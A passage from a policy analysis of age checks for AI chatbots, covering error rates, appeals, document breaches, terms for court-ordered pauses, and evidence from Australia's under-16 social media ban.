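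OpenAI's reported 12% miss rate can replace the invented one, but the adult error rate still has to be a guess. The last two rows of the table use the same 5% and 15% as before.

| Check | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of minors, flags 5% of adults | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Catches 97%, flags 15% | 3,000 | 135,000 | 58% |
| Catches 88% (reported for OpenAI), flags 5% (assumed) | 12,000 | 45,000 | 34% |
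| Catches 88%, flags 15% (assumed) | 12,000 | 135,000 | 61% |

The example's ratio of one minor to nine adults is close to ChatGPT's own. OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users. With a billion users in that ratio, a system that missed 12% of minors would leave about 12 million of them in the adult version each week, and one that misclassified 5% of adults would put about 45 million of them in the teen version.

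The proportion of minors among users matters as much as the accuracy of the check. If only 20,000 of the million users were minors, the first check would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three quarters of those flagged would be adults. A company with few young users can truthfully say that a check mostly inconveniences adults, even if its software is as good as a competitor's.

### Appeals, unequal errors and stolen documents

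An adult wrongly placed in the teen version has a reason to appeal, but a 15-year-old placed in the adult version usually doesn't, so appeals correct only the first kind of error. OpenAI tells parents that if ChatGPT wrongly decides their teenager has turned 18, they cannot verify the teenager's age themselves and should talk to the teenager about doing it. A company that judged its system by complaints would hear almost entirely about adults mistaken for minors and might loosen the check. To find the minors it misses, it would need test accounts or a sample of users whose ages it had confirmed.

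An appeal can also introduce new errors. In the example, the first check caught 90,000 minors. If all of them appealed by taking a selfie test that wrongly passed 2% of them, 1,800 would get adult accounts. Unlimited attempts would raise that number, so it makes sense to allow one or two selfies and then require a document.

Some groups are more likely than others to get a wrong result. In the NIST tests, Yoti's newest algorithm estimated that 0.8% of boys aged 14 to 17 were 25 or older, compared with 5.6% of girls. Regula's algorithm, one of the most accurate, made this mistake with about 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and almost none of the 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. A service that relied on either algorithm would protect girls less well than boys. The Australian trial also found lower accuracy for some non-white users and for women and girls near the age limits.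 It found too few Indigenous people in the photographs that developers use for training.

An average error rate can hide these differences, so a regulator should set a maximum error rate for every large group. These limits should also apply to software that predicts age from behaviour, which might, for example, misclassify adults with learning disabilities as children because of how they write. No company appears to have published results by group for this kind of software.

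Companies also end up holding identity documents from adults who appeal. In October 2025 Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the contractor had used to review appeals over age. Victims can't change their birth date or face as they could a stolen password.

Persona's seven-day limit reduces this risk, but a thief could still take a week's worth of documents. The risk is also lower because OpenAI never receives the images. Biometric Update quotes a concern from the Australian trial that some companies were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had verified their age, which meant collecting and keeping more data than necessary. A law that requires age checks should forbid this and set a deadline for deleting the data.

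### Checking everyone or flagging children

A phone or app store can also hold the age information and pass it to each service, so the user doesn't have to prove their age to every chatbot. Texas's SB 2420, which the governor signed in May 2025, requires app stores to verify every account holder's age and assign each holder to one of four bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and adult. Minors need approval for each download from a parent whose account is linked to theirs, and the store tells the app's developer which band the user is in. A federal judge blocked the law that December, shortly before it was due to take effect, and Texas appealed.

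California's AB 1043 takes a lighter approach. From January 2027, the device's operating system will ask whoever sets up an account for the user's age or birth date, and send the user's age band to apps. The law doesn't require a document to prove the age.

ITIF proposes an even simpler system, a "trustworthy child flag" that lets a parent mark a device account as a child's, either at first set-up or later. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content for the child. Parents would set the flag once per device, and other adults would not have to do anything. ITIF opposes checking all users' ages, for much the same reasons as EFF.

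The child flag's main advantage is that it would rarely misclassify an adult. Its weakness is that a service would treat every child without a flag as an adult. Like other parental controls, it would do least for children whose parents take no interest, and it would also miss a child using a cousin's old phone. The flag would also reveal that a child is using the device to every website, including those that might exploit this.

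Supporters of universal checks can point to those children. A check on everyone doesn't depend on a parent, and it covers a teenager who opens ChatGPT in a browser on a friend's laptop, whom app-store signals often miss. But a universal document check would collect identity documents from 900,000 adults to find 100,000 minors. Courts also haven't yet decided whether a state can require this for chatbots.

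The two approaches work better together. Suppose that parents flag 60,000 of the 100,000 minors in the example. Those flags alone would miss 40,000 minors, four times as many as the first check. If the company added a fairly lenient prediction from behaviour that caught 80% of the remaining minors and wrongly flagged 2% of adults, it would miss 8,000 minors and wrongly flag 18,000 adults. Both numbers are lower than with the first check alone. These figures are invented, and unsupervised children might be harder to detect than others, but they illustrate why a company with reliable device signals could treat fewer adults as possible minors.

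### Matching the check to the restriction

Age checks can be less accurate when a mistake removes a feature than when it closes an account. An adult who loses romantic role-play by mistake can still use the chatbot for work and can take a selfie to get the feature back. Declared ages, device signals and predictions from behaviour are good enough for this, and the company can treat users as minors when the prediction is uncertain. For explicit role-play, the company could avoid predictions by switching the feature off for everyone until they prove that they are adults, so that only people who wanted it would have to show a document or a token. Stewart and colleagues note that a 2022 California law offers companies a similar choice between estimating users' ages and giving all users the protections meant for children.

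Rules that change at 13 or 16 are harder to enforce because facial age estimation works poorly at those ages and many of the users have no identity documents. An age band entered by a parent is probably the best evidence available. It will sometimes be wrong, which is tolerable if the only consequence is that a 15-year-old gets the memory settings meant for a 16-year-old.

Closing an account requires much stronger evidence. Under the GUARD Act, an adult who failed the age check would lose a companion and perhaps years of conversations. A company should use age predictions only to decide whom to ask for proof of age, then accept a document or a reusable token. Facial age estimation with a buffer could spare most older adults from showing either. The company should also keep a frozen account's contents until the user has had time to appeal.

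Florida's request to keep minors off ChatGPT would be the hardest to carry out, because a wrong decision could lock an adult out of a tool they need for work. A temporary order is also a poor reason to collect identity documents from every adult in the state, since the documents could leak long after the order ended. A judge who granted the request could have OpenAI begin with accounts that minors registered under their real age or that parents linked to their own. OpenAI could then ask for proof of age only from users whose behaviour strongly suggested they were under 18. Some teenagers would keep their access, but the court could limit how many by capping the share of minors the checks may miss and having an outside auditor measure the actual share with test accounts.

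## Restoring access and measuring whether a restriction worked

A temporary order needs conditions for ending it, and the company should have to meet the most important ones before access returns. In Italy, ChatGPT returned before the company had met the condition on age checks. Officials also need to check whether a pause is protecting anyone while it lasts, since minors may get round it or switch to another chatbot. The closest large test of such a restriction is Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect on 10 December 2025.

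### Terms for ending a pause

A pause can work like a product recall only if the company knows what would count as a repair. Suppose a court has closed a companion service's open-ended chat to minors because its characters made sexual advances on accounts registered to children. The conditions for return might read:

> A tester chosen by the court and paid by the company holds 3,000 varied conversations on accounts registered to 16- and 17-year-olds. If no character makes a sexual advance, open-ended chat reopens to that age group. It reopens to 13- to 15-year-olds six months later if a test on accounts registered to their age group has the same result. The company may attempt each test twice a year. The court reviews the order on 1 June 2027, whether or not the company has applied. After chat reopens, the tester repeats the test every three months. If characters make sexual advances in seven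 or more of the 3,000 conversations, chat closes to all minors within two days.

If a test of 3,000 conversations finds no failures, the failure rate is below about one in 1,000 by the rule of three, as long as the characters and prompts vary enough. A company needs a much lower failure rate than that to be fairly sure of passing. If its characters made advances in one conversation in 10,000, it would still fail about a quarter of the time, so a second attempt is fair. Unlimited attempts would be unfair because a service that failed once in 1,000 conversations would have only a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a better than even chance of passing at least one in 14.

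The threshold for closing chat again is looser, so that one unlucky result doesn't shut every teenager out of a service that is within the limit. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, about 3% of tests would still show seven or more failures by chance.

The review date matters most if the company never applies, because the court then has to decide openly whether to narrow, lift or keep the restriction. The order should also state what happens if the court misses the date. For a fault this serious, the pause could continue for another three months, after which someone would have to decide.

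The company could restore access by feature instead of by age, reopening guided stories first, then chat without memory, then chat with memory. This suits a service whose age checks can't tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, though it exposes younger children sooner to anything the test missed.

A company could meet these terms and leave many children no safer. The cheapest way would be to block sexual advances only on accounts registered to minors. A 14-year-old who had registered as an adult would still encounter the unrestricted characters. The company would also have a reason to loosen its age checks, because the test would not count minors it mistook for adults. It could also replace explicit advances with characters that play possessive boyfriends but never mention sex. Or it could make its characters end any conversation that touched on sex, so that a girl trying to report abuse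 would get no answer.

A better draft would have the tester register some accounts as adults and write on them as a 14-year-old would. It would count romantic pursuit as a failure, add conversations in which a child discloses abuse, and require a minimum share of those to end in a referral to help. It would also require a new test after any major change to the model. Each addition makes the test slower and gives an honest company another way to fail by bad luck, so the court should focus on the evasions that would save the company the most money or keep it the most users.

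### What to measure during the pause

The company's own count of minors is almost useless once a pause begins. It falls to nearly zero on the first day because the minors who remain have accounts registered to adults, so officials need evidence from outside the company.

| Measure | Possible source | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Minors' use of the restricted service | Repeated surveys; usage records from volunteers' phones | Minors have a new reason to hide their use |
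| Their use of other chatbots | The same surveys and records, service by service | A fixed list of apps misses new ones |
| Help-seeking | Crisis lines, school counsellors, a survey question about whom they last told | A rise could mean more distress or more willingness to ask |
| Serious incidents | Emergency departments, police, coroners | Numbers too small for a short pause |

Serious incidents matter most, but they are the hardest outcome to use in judging whether a pause worked. In a state where 60 minors die by suicide in a typical year, chance alone would move that number between about 45 and 75, so a pause that saved five lives would not show up in the annual total. Emergency visits for self-harm are more common and would give an earlier signal, though hospitals would have to record them the same way before and after the pause began.

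### When use falls much more than risk

In this illustrative example, minors spend 100 hours on a chatbot, and each hour carries one unit of risk. After a pause, 60 of those hours stop, 15 continue because minors get around the pause, and 25 move to a service that is twice as risky.

| What happens to the hours | Hours | Risk per hour | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue by circumvention | 15 | 1 | 15 |
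| Move to another service | 25 | 2 | 50 |
| All | 100 | | 65 |

Use of the restricted service has fallen by 85%, but risk has fallen by only 35%. An official who measured only use would greatly overstate the pause's success. If the other service were 3.4 times as risky as the restricted one, the 25 hours there would carry 85 units of risk, and the total would be back to 100.

A ratio of 3.4 is plausible. In the simulated health crises that Virginia's technology commission described, companion chatbots failed to respond appropriately nearly four times as often as general-purpose ones. If the 25 hours went to a service no riskier than the first, risk would fall by 60%.

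The example also assumes that circumvention leaves the risk per hour unchanged. A minor who gets back in with an adult account may lose the protections meant for teenagers. If that doubled the risk of those 15 hours, the overall fall would shrink from 35% to 20%. The calculation also leaves out any benefit minors would have gained from the 60 hours that stop.

### Comparing minors inside and outside the rule

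Comparing surveys from before and after a pause can't separate the pause's effect from everything else that changed in those months. *Early days, early insights* (2026), a study by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that children were doing more homework three months after the ban. The most likely explanation is that the first survey ran at the end of the school year and into the summer holidays.

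Researchers can estimate a restriction's effect by comparing places with and without it. Suppose Florida bars minors from ChatGPT, and the share of 15- to 17-year-olds who use it daily falls from 40% to 22%. In Georgia, which has no such restriction, the share falls from 40% to 36% over the same months. The restriction would then explain about 14 of Florida's 18 percentage points, provided that nothing else affected the two states differently. Surveys from several earlier dates would show whether daily use had been changing similarly in both states before the restriction.

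This comparison can also make a successful order look useless. If the Florida order led OpenAI to repair its parental alerts nationwide, teenagers in Georgia would become safer too, and the gap between the states would shrink.

The alternative is to compare people just under the age limit with people just over it, who should otherwise be much alike. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, recruited 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the ban and surveyed 408 of them again roughly three months after it began. They plotted social media use against age, fitted one line for those under 16 and another for those over 16, and looked for a jump between the lines at the age limit.

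The study found no clear jump, but the result is almost uninformative because the analysis includes only adolescents close to their 16th birthday, which left 87 for the question about daily use. The estimated difference was about five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. The team had planned to detect a gap of 45 points and acknowledges that the study was too small.

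Other things also change at 16. It is the age of consent in most Australian states, and Barnes and colleagues note that adolescents can get a learner's driving licence and leave school at about that age. Some of those just over 16 had also been under the ban until a few weeks earlier, and many had younger friends who were still under it. A chatbot limit at 18 would have a similar problem, because many teenagers finish school then and stop needing help with homework. Researchers could compare the change at 18 in states with and without the rule, since school ends in both.

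Surveys also rely on honest answers. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* describes a longer Australian study intended to measure 10- to 15-year-olds' time on social media objectively over 18 months, alongside their mental health.

A staged return would allow a stronger test than any of these. When chat reopened to 16- and 17-year-olds, the company could admit a randomly chosen half of those whose families agreed, and let the others in two months later. Because the groups were chosen at random, differences between them in sleep, distress or time with friends would be much easier to interpret. Those differences would shrink if the teenagers who were waiting used another chatbot, and two months is too short to show lasting effects on friendship. But the test would still give researchers better evidence than they now have on minors' ordinary use of chatbots.

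### Australia's under-16 limit

Australia's law requires social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. It initially covered ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. A platform that fails to take these steps can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. By March 2026, platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Social Media Today.

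That figure isn't decisive, since Australia has only about two million people aged 10 to 15. As Daily Excelsior's *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban* points out, one child may hold several accounts, and the regulator's report didn't count the new accounts children had opened since December. Surveys give a better idea of what children did. BFI's *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a brief from an economics institute at the University of Chicago, covers 507 Australian teenagers and compares those under the ban with slightly older ones.

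| Survey, early 2026 | Group under the ban | Used a restricted platform | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety | 803 children aged 10 to 15 | 81.5% in the past four weeks | 85.9% before the ban |
| Barnes and colleagues | Adolescents aged 14 and 15 | 89% in the past week | 98% before the ban |
| BFI | Adolescents aged 14 and 15 | 63.8% in the past week | 87.1% of 16- to 18-year-olds |

The last two surveys covered the same ages at about the same time, but their results differ by 25 points, so neither level is very reliable. Barnes and colleagues recruited partly through social media advertisements, which may have attracted heavier users. The comparisons within each survey are more useful, and all suggest a modest fall. The gap in the Chicago survey probably overstates the ban's effect, because younger teenagers tend to use social media less anyway.

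One comparison is more favorable to the ban. Barnes and colleagues found that daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. The two changes differ by 18 percentage points, but this result depends on only about 100 older adolescents, whose use may have risen for unrelated reasons.

Account ownership fell more than use did. eSafety found that the share of children with an account on a restricted platform dropped from 52.4% to 42.1%. About 13% of all children went from having an account to having none, but most of them still used the platforms without one.

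**Circumvention.** Many children kept their accounts without needing to evade anything. Of those who still had an account, 50.2% said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% had an account that listed their age as 16 or over, 18.2% said an age check had got their age wrong, and only 7.4% had used a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Children could give more than one reason. Barnes and colleagues found that 29% of the 12- and 13-year-olds who still used restricted platforms did so through someone else's account.

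**Displacement.** The share of children who used messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and more of them used Pinterest, which the ban didn't cover. Some of the initial switching to other apps faded quickly. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Compliance Update* (2026), a ministerial briefing, reports 1,571 downloads of Bluesky in the first week of December 2025 and 136 in the last two weeks of the month.

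There is little sign so far that children replaced social media with chatbots. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. In the survey by Barnes and colleagues, 23% to 40% of each age group thought they now spent less time with AI companions, and 8% to 12% thought they spent more. But most children were still on social media, so they had little lost use to replace.

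**Wellbeing.** eSafety found no significant change in children's sleep quality, self-esteem, distress or general wellbeing. Of the children surveyed, 65.4% said the ban had not affected them, 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. These results show very little about how leaving social media affects children, since only about 3% of the sample went from having an account to not using the platforms at all. Even if leaving had raised their wellbeing by half a standard deviation, the average for all the children would have risen by 0.015 standard deviations, and the smallest change eSafety could distinguish from chance was 0.09.

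The regulator blames the platforms for the weak results and stresses that three months is very early. *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, from the regulator's academic partner, the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center, also points to the half of account holders whom platforms had never asked to confirm their age. Rintoul, in *No tech platforms fined under Aussie under-16 social media ban*, reports that one app let users retry an age check 24 times a day.

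Critics think better age checks may not be enough. In *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) found that about 25% of 14- and 15-year-olds were obeying the social media ban after four months and about 5% after six. Teenagers said they would leave only after two in three of their peers had, and they saw those who obeyed as less popular. Most of the 15 young people in the focus groups for *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (Nansen, Sandberg and Bliss, 2026) saw the ban as unfair and ineffective.

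Both explanations are plausible. Peer pressure may well explain why teenagers who had left came back, but not why a platform never asked a child's age. If the regulator is right, use should drop sharply once platforms check everyone's age. The regulator plans surveys at six, 12 and 24 months, which should show whether this happens.

The Australian government has compared its social media ban to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). A drinking age can do some good even though many teenagers drink. But a shop assistant can ask for identification at every sale, while BFI notes that a teenager can open social media on any device at any time.

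As of 19 August 2026, eight months after the ban began, the regulator had still not taken any platform to court for a penalty, though its head called enforcement action "likely", according to MLex (2026). The law's wording makes such cases harder. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* explains that the regulator must prove that a platform lacked appropriate systems, and that showing children still have accounts isn't enough. A chatbot order that set a maximum failure rate would avoid much of the argument over whether a company's systems were appropriate.

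### Why chatbots may differ

Teenagers who leave social media lose touch with friends who stay, but they can use a chatbot whether or not their friends do. A 15-year-old could give up ChatGPT without waiting for two thirds of her classmates to do the same, or switch to Gemini without persuading any of them to join her. A pause on one chatbot might therefore reduce use of that service more than Australia's ban reduced use of social media, but more of that use might move to other services. Florida's proposed order makes such switching more likely because it covers only one company.

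Britain's age checks for pornography sites may be a closer guide, since people mostly use those sites alone, as they do chatbots. Barnes and colleagues cite falls of 30% to 50% in access after the checks began. The real fall was probably smaller, because subscriptions to some VPN services rose by more than 1,000%. The figures also include adults who didn't want to prove their age.

Australian children could still watch YouTube without an account. A companion service could prevent this by requiring an account for every chat, but some chatbots work without one, and a teenager with a good computer can download a model and run it at home. Schoolwork also makes chatbots different, since a pupil who switches to another one for an assignment is not necessarily taking a risk.

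Secrecy could matter more with chatbots than with social media. Among Australian children who had recently used social media, the share whose parents didn't know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after the ban, according to eSafety. Some children may have started hiding their use, and some parents may have assumed that the law had ended it. Friends can see what a teenager posts on Instagram, but if she tells a chatbot that she wants to die, a parent who believes she no longer has access has little reason to check her messages.
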